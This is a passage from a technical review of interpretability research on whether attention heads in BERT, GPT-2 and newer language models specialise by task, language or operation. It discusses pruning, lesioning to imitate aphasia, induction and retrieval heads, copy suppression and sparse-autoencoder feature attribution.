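The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in the third run's gates that the first two runs predict. Tagging varied more from run to run than either kind of parsing did. He and Choi suggest that tagging is so easy that a small and varying set of heads is enough, which would make few heads strictly necessary. But ease cannot be the only reason, because named entity recognition is harder and varied slightly more.

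Some of the difference between tasks may also be variation between runs. A value of 0.76 in the last column corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, only a little higher than the 0.84 between tagging and constituency parsing. The comparison is rough, since the first figure comes from predicting a single run and the second from comparing averages. All the runs started from the same pre-trained BERT, so they do not show whether a BERT trained from another seed would behave the same way.

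### The stem cell hypothesis

He and Choi wanted to explain why training BERT on several of these tasks at once made it worse. Without pruning, the model trained on all five scored 0.07 to 0.63 points lower on each task than the models trained on that task alone. They also tried all ten pairs of tasks, and the two tasks never both benefited.

One proposed explanation is that many tasks use some of the same heads in BERT. Like stem cells, these heads can specialise in any one task, but not in several very different tasks at once.

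As evidence, the researchers examined BERT's heads before any further training. The five tasks use 203 labels, including 49 part-of-speech tags, and for each label they looked for the head whose attention or output identified it best. Some heads did very well, including one that found the root of a sentence, usually its main verb, 96% of the time. Since there are more labels than heads, some heads must be best for more than one label.

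However, even if a head identifies a label best, BERT may not use it for that label. The drop in the joint model's scores is not clear evidence about heads either, because the five tasks also share BERT's feed-forward layers and could equally be conflicting there.

A more basic problem is that fine-tuning can give heads new roles, as the extra training did in Voita and colleagues' study. For models fine-tuned without pruning, He and Choi themselves report that the best heads for a label are no longer in regular locations, and they suggest that knowledge moves from the stem-cell heads to others.

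The overlap may also partly reflect a shared preference for certain layers. All five tasks mostly used heads in layers 5 to 8. If two tasks each kept 10 of the 12 heads in each of the same six layers and 2 of the 12 in each of the other six, choosing at random within each layer, their patterns would still correlate at about 0.44, or slightly more after averaging over three runs. The correlations in BERT are higher than this, so the shared layers probably don't explain all of the overlap. Comparing the tasks' heads within each layer would test this better.

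### Separation that appears during training

In 2020, Jo and Myaeng tested sentence representations from individual heads on ten linguistic tasks. Such tests do not show whether a model needs a particular head to perform a task. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing heads.

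In one experiment, researchers trained BERT-base on five tasks at once: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases, checking whether a sentence answers a question, sorting news by topic and judging sentiment. They then removed the 30% of heads that were most important for one task and measured the effect on all five.

Removing a task's own top heads lowered its accuracy most, but often only slightly more than removing another task's top heads. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 83.9% to 58.2% without that task's own top heads, and to 59.3% without the top heads for answering questions. Removing a random 30% of heads only lowered it to 80.7%, so the two tasks depended heavily on the same heads. Sorting news by topic shared less with other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 80.0% without its own top heads, but stayed between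 86.5% and 92.0% without those of another task.

Most of this separation seems to come from the additional training. In a related experiment with pairs of tasks, Li and colleagues kept the pre-trained BERT fixed and trained only the output layers, and most pairs showed little separation. They also found that heads separate less when the two tasks are more similar.

### Newer models without task-specific training

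Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, avoided the problem of fine-tuning by studying five pre-trained models without changing them. The models are all from 2024 and include Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Five of their ten tasks tested the form of language, such as choosing *are* after *The keys on the cabinet*. The other five required facts or reasoning, such as naming the capital of France.

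For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between heads, feed-forward layers, inputs and outputs. The circuit had to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried values from a changed input, such as *The key on the cabinet*. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

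The overlap was small, with a median of 0.11 over all pairs of tasks and 0.15 between tasks about linguistic form. Two random circuits that each contained 2% of a model's connections would overlap at about 0.01, so the tasks shared more connections than chance would produce. Most of the shared connections ran between feed-forward layers, and every circuit included all of these layers. When Hanna and colleagues counted whole heads and feed-forward layers instead of connections, most pairs still overlapped little.

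This is much less sharing than in BERT. The breadth of the tasks may explain the difference, as may the models and the fine-tuning. Tagging covers every word in ordinary text, so it can draw on many kinds of information. Choosing *is* or *are* in a set of similar sentences is a far narrower task. Narrow tasks can easily have different circuits even if no head is devoted to a part of speech.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper separation for some broad abilities. They studied six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Testing every head separately would have taken up to 1,920 evaluations per task, so they switched off random groups of heads instead, often using only 100 or 200 evaluations. They then estimated each head's effect by regression, assuming that only a few heads matter much.

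In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top five heads for mathematics, out of 1,024 heads in total, lowered the score on school-level word problems by 40.6 percentage points but the average on four general tests by only 1.0. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores fell by 60.5 and 1.0 points. The heads for writing code and for swearing were also fairly specific to their tasks. The heads for rhyming were less specific. Removing the top five in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the rhyming score by 18.3 points and the general average by 2.7.

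These results are good evidence that a few heads can be necessary for one ability and nearly irrelevant to others. But those heads are not sufficient on their own. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads a task depends on and removed most of the others, performance was poor.

The study also found "universal heads" that many tasks depend on, and excluded them from the task-specific sets. Removing a single universal head from the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in coding and 37.9 on the general tests. A list of the most important heads for mathematics would therefore look less specialised if it included universal heads.

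### Sets of heads that imitate aphasia

If grammar and meaning depended on different heads, removing one set should produce something like Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and its grammar breaks down. Removing another set should produce something like Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. Both are losses of language ability after brain damage, such as a stroke.

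*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes a search for such sets in 11 models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3.5-9B and including Llama 2 and Pythia models. Each model had to tell the story of Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, two tasks that clinicians also give to patients.

The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. They added 259 examples of scrambled model output, such as loops and stray brackets, so that the classifier would not mistake such output for aphasic speech. It correctly classified 83.3% of the transcripts it had not seen.

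The search removes heads one at a time and ranks them by how strongly the classifier then assigns the model's answer to the target type. It then removes heads cumulatively, starting from the top of the ranking, until the classifier gives the target type a probability above 0.5. Finally, it restores each head whose removal is not needed to keep the probability above that threshold.

Each model had two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type), which gave 66 settings in total. The search succeeded in 54 of them, and in the other 12 the output was scrambled. The classifier that guided the search also judged its success, which could inflate the figure, but human experts agreed with its labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers. Some of the sets of heads were large, such as the 101 removed to make Llama-2-13B-chat produce Broca-like speech.

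The Broca and Wernicke sets overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set. Across the 13 available pairs, they had 517 heads in common, three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

The effect also hardly ever carried over to new prompts. When the researchers gave the models with Broca or Wernicke sets removed the other narrative task and five further prompts, only 1 of the 184 scored answers showed the targeted type. Removing heads clearly caused general damage, though. On a test of comprehension and repetition, models with heads removed got a median of 4 of 15 items right, against 8.5 when intact.

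*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* presents the head sets as discrete circuits for separate language functions. The result for new prompts makes this hard to accept, because a set of heads responsible for grammar should affect grammar in other answers too. It seems more likely that the search found combinations of heads that push one particular answer over the classifier's threshold.

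Adding a vector to the residual stream worked better than removing heads. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from those on patients' transcripts, and added the result at one layer. On new prompts, the classifier found the targeted type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for head removal in the same models. The difference between the two types of aphasia therefore seems easier to find in the residual stream than in a set of heads. The types were still far from separate, since the Broca and Wernicke vectors pointed in similar directions.

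### Damaging models without a target

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of the comparison with aphasia. They damaged models systematically and recorded what happened, rather than searching for damage that produces a chosen type of speech. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. A language model then checked 112,426 outputs for the symptoms that clinicians look for.

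All the symptoms occurred in the damaged models' outputs, but at quite different rates than in 6,000 human responses, mostly from people with aphasia. Repetition affected 43.4% of model outputs, compared with 10.9% of human responses, while difficulty finding words affected 0.3%, compared with 22.2%. In a smaller sample labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classic aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

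Some of the repetition may have occurred because the models always generated the most likely next token, which Roll and colleagues note can amplify loops, whereas the October study penalised repetition. This difference in method would not explain why the other symptoms so rarely combined into syndromes.

Two other studies from 2026 give more support to the comparison with aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* reports human-like aphasia types after damage to groups of neurons or to "experts", feed-forward blocks that some models use selectively. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* reports that damaged models make the same kinds of errors as stroke survivors when naming pictures, but substitute similar-sounding words less often.

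None of these three studies removed individual heads. Roll and colleagues, for example, damaged all the heads in a layer together, so their results cannot show whether heads within a layer have different functions. They did find that missing function words and word endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts and halting speech were most common after damage to layers about 60% of the way through the model.

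### Heads for particular languages

Heads separate more clearly by language than by linguistic task. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, estimated how much each head in three multilingual models helps predict Wikipedia text in a given language. For each language, they switched off the top 2% of heads, excluding any that were important for all languages.

They measured the damage in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In Aya-23-8B, a 2024 model with 1,024 heads, suppressing the Chinese heads raised perplexity on Chinese from 8.66 to 14.1, while suppressing the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.94. Suppressing the English heads raised perplexity on English from 8.18 to 9.57. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when that language's own heads were suppressed. Suppressing the English heads also made the models less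 likely to reply in English to text in another language.

Other heads mattered for every language. In Aya-23-8B, about 1% of heads were of this kind, and removing them lowered the average score for summaries in seven languages from 78.5 to 66.2. Removing random heads lowered it only to 77.7.

Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, removed 384 heads in the later layers of the same model one at a time and tested it on 500 questions, each asked in both English and Hindi. Naufil reports that some heads affect only English, some only Hindi, and others both.

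This is weaker evidence. Naufil lists only 12 heads that affect neither language, which suggests that changing very few answers was enough to count as an effect. In one example, removing any one of eight heads changed the correct answer *insoluble uranium compounds* to *soluble uranium compounds*. It is unlikely that all eight specialise in this distinction. The model probably gave the two answers similar scores, so many small changes could switch its answer.

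Languages may be easier to separate than parts of speech. Chinese and English texts share few tokens, so even an early head can use the starting vectors to distinguish them. But nouns and verbs appear together in nearly every sentence, and a model usually has to relate them to each other.

### Removing heads to improve a task

A head can also help with one task and interfere with another. Michel et al. and Kovaleva et al. saw scores rise after removing some heads, though luck may explain part of those gains. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, reduced the influence of luck by choosing the heads on one set of examples and measuring the effect on another.

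Researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B on arithmetic, coding, yes-or-no questions and choosing a sensible continuation of a text. For each model and task, they ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. They then tried all combinations of up to three heads from the top ten.

Accuracy improved in all 12 cases, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points, with a median gain of 2.1. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose arithmetic score rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some of the small gains may be due to chance. Qwen's 1.4-point gain in arithmetic, for example, is only 14 more correct answers out of 1,000.

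To show how training could produce such heads, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a small attention model with three heads and two tasks. Both tasks supply an input $U$, which is either 1 or −1. Task A should ignore it, while task B should multiply it by a number $a$. If the model gives $U$ a weight of $w$ and otherwise makes no mistakes, its squared errors are:

$$L_A = w^2, \qquad L_B = (a - w)^2$$

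Training on both tasks equally gives the compromise $w = a/2$, with an error of $a^2/4$ on each. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training from small starting values concentrates the use of $U$ in a particular head. Removing that head sets $w$ to 0, which eliminates the error on task A and raises the error on task B to $a^2$.

The example illustrates the kind of conflict that He and Choi suspected in BERT, in which several tasks require the same heads to do different things. It does not show that this conflict occurs in the three language models, because Nguyen and colleagues did not examine what the removed heads compute.

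## Heads whose role is an operation, such as copying

The best evidence for specialised heads concerns heads defined by an operation, such as copying, rather than by the kind of word they read. A head that copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word can do so for names, verbs, punctuation or computer code. Researchers have traced such operations through the weights of several models, tested them on text without any grammar, and removed the heads to see whether the model gets worse at the corresponding task.

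### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A now occurs again, the head raises the score of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and worked out from its weights how they operate.

Take the text *Marie Curie met Marie*, and treat each word as one token. The likely next token is *Curie*. A head at the second *Marie* cannot find it just by matching *Marie* with *Marie*, because that leads to the first *Marie*, one token too early. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

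1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at *Curie* now also records that its predecessor was *Marie*.
2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second *Marie* represents *Marie*, and its keys represent the predecessor of each token. The best match is therefore *Curie*.
3. The induction head copies *Curie* from that position, which raises the score of *Curie* as the next token.

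The reading and writing matrices handle different tokens in this process. Leaving out rescaling and smaller terms, the induction head's scores and its effect on the logits are:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{e(t_i)\,W_{QK}\,\bigl(e(t_{j-1})\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\bigr)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \Delta\text{logits}_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,e(t_j)\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

Here $e(t)$ is the starting vector of token $t$, $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ determines what the previous-token head writes, and $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into logits. The score depends on $t_{j-1}$, the token before the candidate, while the copied content depends on $t_j$, the candidate itself. The part of speech of *Curie* therefore barely affects whether the head attends to it.

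Elhage and colleagues checked the weights for both matching and copying. A matrix that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that reading a token raises that token's own score. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In their model, all the induction heads were at the positive extreme for both operations.

They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Random tokens form no phrases or grammatical relations, and none is a likely successor of another. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When there was no earlier occurrence, they attended to the first token, as null attention.

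Induction heads do not all work the same way internally. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report signs of a second method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the token after that copy.

A model can also have more than one induction head, and GPT-2 small has five known ones. Wang's 2026 study found a more concentrated weak point in the residual stream, where deleting two directions destroyed 82% to 96% of the ability to continue repeated patterns in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

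### Do induction heads explain learning from context?

Language models can often learn a pattern or task from their input text without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of this learning. They studied 34 models during training and measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th.

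Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this gap jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, did not show this jump.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the models. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, a step that otherwise requires a previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

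For large models, the evidence is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they note that other ways of combining heads across layers may develop at the same time. But they found that some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters do more than literal copying. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as *purple snake: 2* and *March fish: 0*, where the number depends on whether the first word is a colour or a month and the second an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the random-token test.

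Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim by removing heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used a stricter and more common definition of in-context learning, in which the model sees ten worked examples of a task and must solve an eleventh. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find function-vector heads, they took each head's average output on correct examples and inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely.

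Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads but sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. On the older measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, removing induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models. The two studies measure different abilities, so they conflict less than they first appear to.

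Induction heads and function-vector heads are also not fully separate. The typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, although in seven of the 12 models no head was in the top 2% for both roles. Some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so a head's operation can change as the model learns.

Induction heads remain essential for tasks that consist of continuing a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

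### A circuit that completes a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how heads with different operations work together when GPT-2 small completes *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* with *Mary*. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56.

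A simple procedure gives the answer: find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. They replaced what one head sent to a particular later component with what it sent when the sentence contained three unrelated names, and measured how much the gap shrank. This led to 26 heads of seven types:

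| Head type | Position where it acts | What it mainly reads | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | *went* | First *John* | Records that *John* came before *went* |
| Duplicate-token | Second *John* | First *John* | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | Second *John* | *went* | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final *to* | Second *John* | Shifts the name movers' attention away from *John* |
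| Name mover | Final *to* | *Mary* | Raises the score of *Mary* |
| Negative name mover | Final *to* | *Mary* | Lowers the score of *Mary* |
| Backup name mover | Final *to* | Names, in varying ways | Copies *Mary* if the name movers are missing |

The name movers favour *Mary* because of the four S-inhibition heads, even though *John* is also a proper noun and occurs twice. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from those heads, the name movers attended more to the first *John* and less to *Mary*, although the parts of speech in the sentence had not changed. A count by tag on these prompts would make the name movers look like proper-noun heads, because they give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59.

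The output of the name movers is also more specific than a word class, because they raise the score of the particular name they read. A head that wrote only "a proper noun comes next" would raise *Mary* and *John* equally and add nothing to the gap between them. Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy specific names by calculating what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

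This test used only names, so it cannot show whether the heads also copy other words. They might act only on names, much as BERT's direct-object head seems to act only on nouns. Wang's 2026 grouping of GPT-2 small's heads provides slight evidence of a broader role, since it puts two of the three name movers together with all five known induction heads.

The circuit accounts for most of the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the logit gap between the two names kept 87% of its size. However, they also found sets of heads whose removal had different effects on the circuit and the full model, by up to 3.09 logits, so the model must have other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

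Their account helped them predict a mistake. If the model rules out whichever name is repeated, then repeating *Mary* as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Inserting a sentence like *Mary had a good day* raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect.

### One head on ordinary text

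All of these sentences came from 15 templates, and a head may do something else on other text. The circuit's induction heads are an example. In its usual role, an induction head would respond to the second *John* by making *went*, the word that followed the first one, a more likely prediction. In this circuit, it helps by indicating where *John* first occurred. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two of these heads also show the usual behaviour on random tokens, so a description based only on the templates or only on random tokens would be incomplete.

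In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one head from the circuit, the negative name mover in layer 10, head 7, on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. This head seems to work against the right answer in the name task, but its behaviour makes more sense on ordinary text. For example, after *All's fair in love and*, earlier layers predict *love* again. The head attends back to *love* and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct word, *war*, more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

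The head's weights match this description closely. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own score is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. When the residual stream holds a prediction of a given token, the head gives that same token its highest attention score in 95.7% of cases.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point, and only the part that lowered the score of the token it was reading. They then calculated:

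$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

$D_{\text{restricted}}$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the restricted head. $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the same quantity when an average replaces the head's direct contribution to the output. The result was 76.9%.

That is an unusually complete account of one head, but the figure depends on the measure. It becomes 82% when measured by the average change in loss, and 45% when measured by the size of the change on each token, whether good or bad. Parts of the same procedure recover more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so the procedure is not specific to copy suppression. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's attention using only the predictions in the residual stream. This preserved 25% of the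 head's effect, or 61% after they allowed for related word forms and fitted an adjustment for each token.

Word class does have a small effect. The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words, such as *of*, *the* and *their*. One of several possible reasons McDougall and colleagues suggest is that an earlier *of* in a text does little to predict whether *of* comes next, so there is no reason for earlier layers to copy it and nothing for the head to suppress. Calling this a "content-word head" would describe which words it affects most but omit that it suppresses them.

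Studying the head on varied text also showed that two behaviours discovered separately were the same operation. Earlier work had described heads that lower the probability of the token an induction head would make more likely. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, layer 10, head 7 does this most strongly on random tokens, and it also suppresses the copied name most strongly in the name task. A single broader description now covers both behaviours, which is more encouraging than finding that the head has two unrelated functions.

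### Retrieval heads in newer models

In newer models, the most studied operation is copying facts from long texts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. A head copies a token if the model outputs that token while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the hidden sentence. Its retrieval score is:

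$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence, and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average reached 0.1.

About 3% to 6% of heads met this standard in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. Masking the top 50, or about 5% of a model's heads, lowered every model's score on the task below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. The hidden sentences were ordinary prose, such as one recommending a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day. A head with a score above 0.5 copies more than half of such a sentence, so it must attend to words from several classes. Many weaker heads copied only a particular phrase.

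The role was stable when developers trained a model further. Retrieval scores in a base model and its later versions correlated at more than 0.8. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is little evidence of whether the role recurs, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked at individual output tokens instead of averages. They used the same copying criterion on five models, including Llama 3.1 from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025:

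| Model | Heads in total | Average number copying at one step | Heads that copied at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 |

Different heads copy at different tokens, so far more heads take part at some point than an average would suggest. The last column counts a head even if it copies only once, so it probably includes some that attended to the right token by chance.

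In Llama 3.1, these changing heads seem to come mostly from the fixed set that averaging identifies, although Lin and colleagues conclude that the two sets are largely distinct. They measure overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The fixed set has 100 heads, about a tenth of the model's total, and an average of 13 heads are active at each step. The overlap therefore cannot exceed about 0.13, even if every active head is in the fixed set. They report 0.124, so about 95% of the active heads must be in the fixed set, even though the active heads change at each step.

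For each token, Lin and colleagues also ran the model once to see which heads were copying, then masked those heads and ran it again. This damaged retrieval in Llama 3.1 far more than masking an equal number of top-ranked fixed heads or random heads. As the number of masked copying heads rose to 20, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though other strong retrieval heads became active. This is good evidence that the model needs the heads that are copying at that moment, but weaker evidence that those heads have a special role, because the researchers chose them after seeing them attend to the correct token.

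*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the test can also miss heads that help the model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, because its score is based on exact copying. Such heads may retrieve just as much information without attending to the exact word the model outputs.

The number of retrieval heads seems to depend little on how many heads a model has. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models of 0.6 billion parameters that divided the same attention capacity into different numbers of heads. Among the heads that could read the whole text, models with 96 narrow heads developed an average of 7.0 retrieval heads, compared with 8.3 for models with 48 wider heads and 6.3 for models with 24 very wide heads. The share of retrieval heads therefore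 rose from about 7% to 26% as the heads became fewer and wider.

The models with the widest heads also retrieved best, scoring 41.2 on a set of long-context tests, compared with 31.3 for those with the narrowest. Results varied considerably between the three training runs of each design, but in a single comparison at 3 billion parameters, the model with wider heads again scored higher (50.9 against 35.9). Head width hardly affected prediction loss or scores on short tasks.

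## Heads with several jobs and jobs shared by several heads

A head that copies names or retrieves facts may also have other jobs, and other heads may do the same job. In GPT-2 small, most heads appear to have several jobs, and even a well-understood job like induction is done by several heads.

### Crediting features to heads

Testing a head on a single task can reveal at most one job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for several jobs at once in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often interpret these features. For example, one might be active inside questions and another when the next number in a sequence should follow.

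The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on the results of the layer's 12 heads, laid end to end. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so the combined vector $z$ has 768:

$$z = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on the current text, $d_i$ is the feature's fixed direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder misses. Each direction also consists of 12 stretches of 64 numbers. The length of stretch $k$, written $d_{i,k}$, indicates how strongly head $k$ writes the feature:

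$$\text{share}(i,k) = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If all 12 heads wrote a feature equally, each would have a share of 0.08. For one feature in layer 7, head 9 has a share of 0.49. A share near half can mean that one head's stretch is much longer than any other's, because the short stretches of the other 11 heads add up. If head 9's stretch were ten times as long as each of the others, its share would be only 0.48.

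For each head, an annotator examined the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether they belonged together. The annotator mostly did not know which heads earlier studies had described, but still identified known induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads. This is good evidence that the method detects real roles, though it has gaps. When the researchers replaced a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 76% to 99% of the benefit it gets from that layer, and they could interpret only about 80% of the features they sampled.

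### How many heads have one job

Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the 144 heads are polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one job. The annotator considered all ten features related in only 14 heads. In another eight, all but one or two of the features fitted together, and counting these as heads with one job would lower the estimate to about 85%. Four more had exactly two groups of features.

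The figure also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 6.9 (layer 6, head 9, both numbered from 0) concern induction, so it counts as having one job. All ten features of head 5.10 raise the scores of words that suit the context, but the annotator counted this as several jobs because some of the contexts were unrelated. The researchers say one could plausibly call it a general context head.

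Looking at only ten features can make a head seem simpler than it is. Feature numbers in layer 5 run past 35,000, so a head whose top ten features belong together may well have another job further down the list. The 14 heads are therefore only candidates for having a single job. Ten unrelated features are better evidence that a head has several jobs, unless the annotator missed what they had in common. One person made all the judgements and spent little time on each head.

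### Digits and web addresses in one head

For head 10.2, the researchers went beyond reading features. Its top features included some for copying whole numbers and others for completing web addresses, so they wrote a set of prompts for each task. In the first set, a noun and a digit appeared early in the text and the noun appeared again later, as in *chapter 7 … chapter*, where the model should predict *7*. The second set contained shortened web addresses ending in random codes.

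They then zero-ablated each head of layer 10 in turn. On both sets, removing head 10.2 increased the loss clearly more than removing any other head in the layer, so the model uses this head for both tasks. Heads in other layers may also contribute, since the comparison covered only layer 10.

### A head that copies prepositions

Head 8.1 is the closest thing in the survey to a part-of-speech head. In each of its top ten features, it reads mainly from an earlier preposition, such as *with*, *from*, *for* or *to*, and raises the score of that same word. It is one of the 14 candidates for a head with a single job.

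Word class only partly describes head 8.1, which raises the score of the particular preposition it attends to, as the name movers do with names. The researchers therefore called it a possible "preposition mover".

Head 8.1 also may not be the only head that handles prepositions, since head 9.10 has features for words that join phrases, including *with* and *by*. The description of 8.1 relies on its top ten features, so it doesn't show how much worse the model would perform without the head, or whether the head also copies other words.

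### Two induction heads that split one job

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but the survey suggested that they are not redundant. Suppose a text contains *Professor Marie Curie*. Head 5.5 attends to *Curie* when *Marie* appears again, whatever comes before *Marie*. Head 5.1 does so mostly when a longer phrase repeats, such as *Professor Marie*.

The researchers checked this without the autoencoders. On repeated sequences of random tokens, both heads attended more to the correct token as the match grew longer, but head 5.1's attention jumped once two or more tokens matched. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct token's score also rose steeply at that point, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant.

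They then took longer matches from ordinary text and altered them so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that would continue the pattern fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 kept about 0.45. The two heads therefore respond to different but overlapping conditions, and both attend strongly to that token when the match is long. A researcher who tested only long matches would think the heads were duplicates, and one who tested only single-token matches would conclude that head 5.1 did very little.

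### Two descriptions of the head that favours nouns

Head 9.0 gives 43% of its counted attention to nouns. In the survey, its features concern specific concepts, such as actions involving the eyes.

Both descriptions refer to the same head, since both studies number GPT-2's layers and heads from 0. Two other heads confirm the match. Vig and Belinkov's previous-token head, 4.11, has the same label in the survey, based on all its top features. The features of their acronym head, 10.10, mainly concern completing capital letters.

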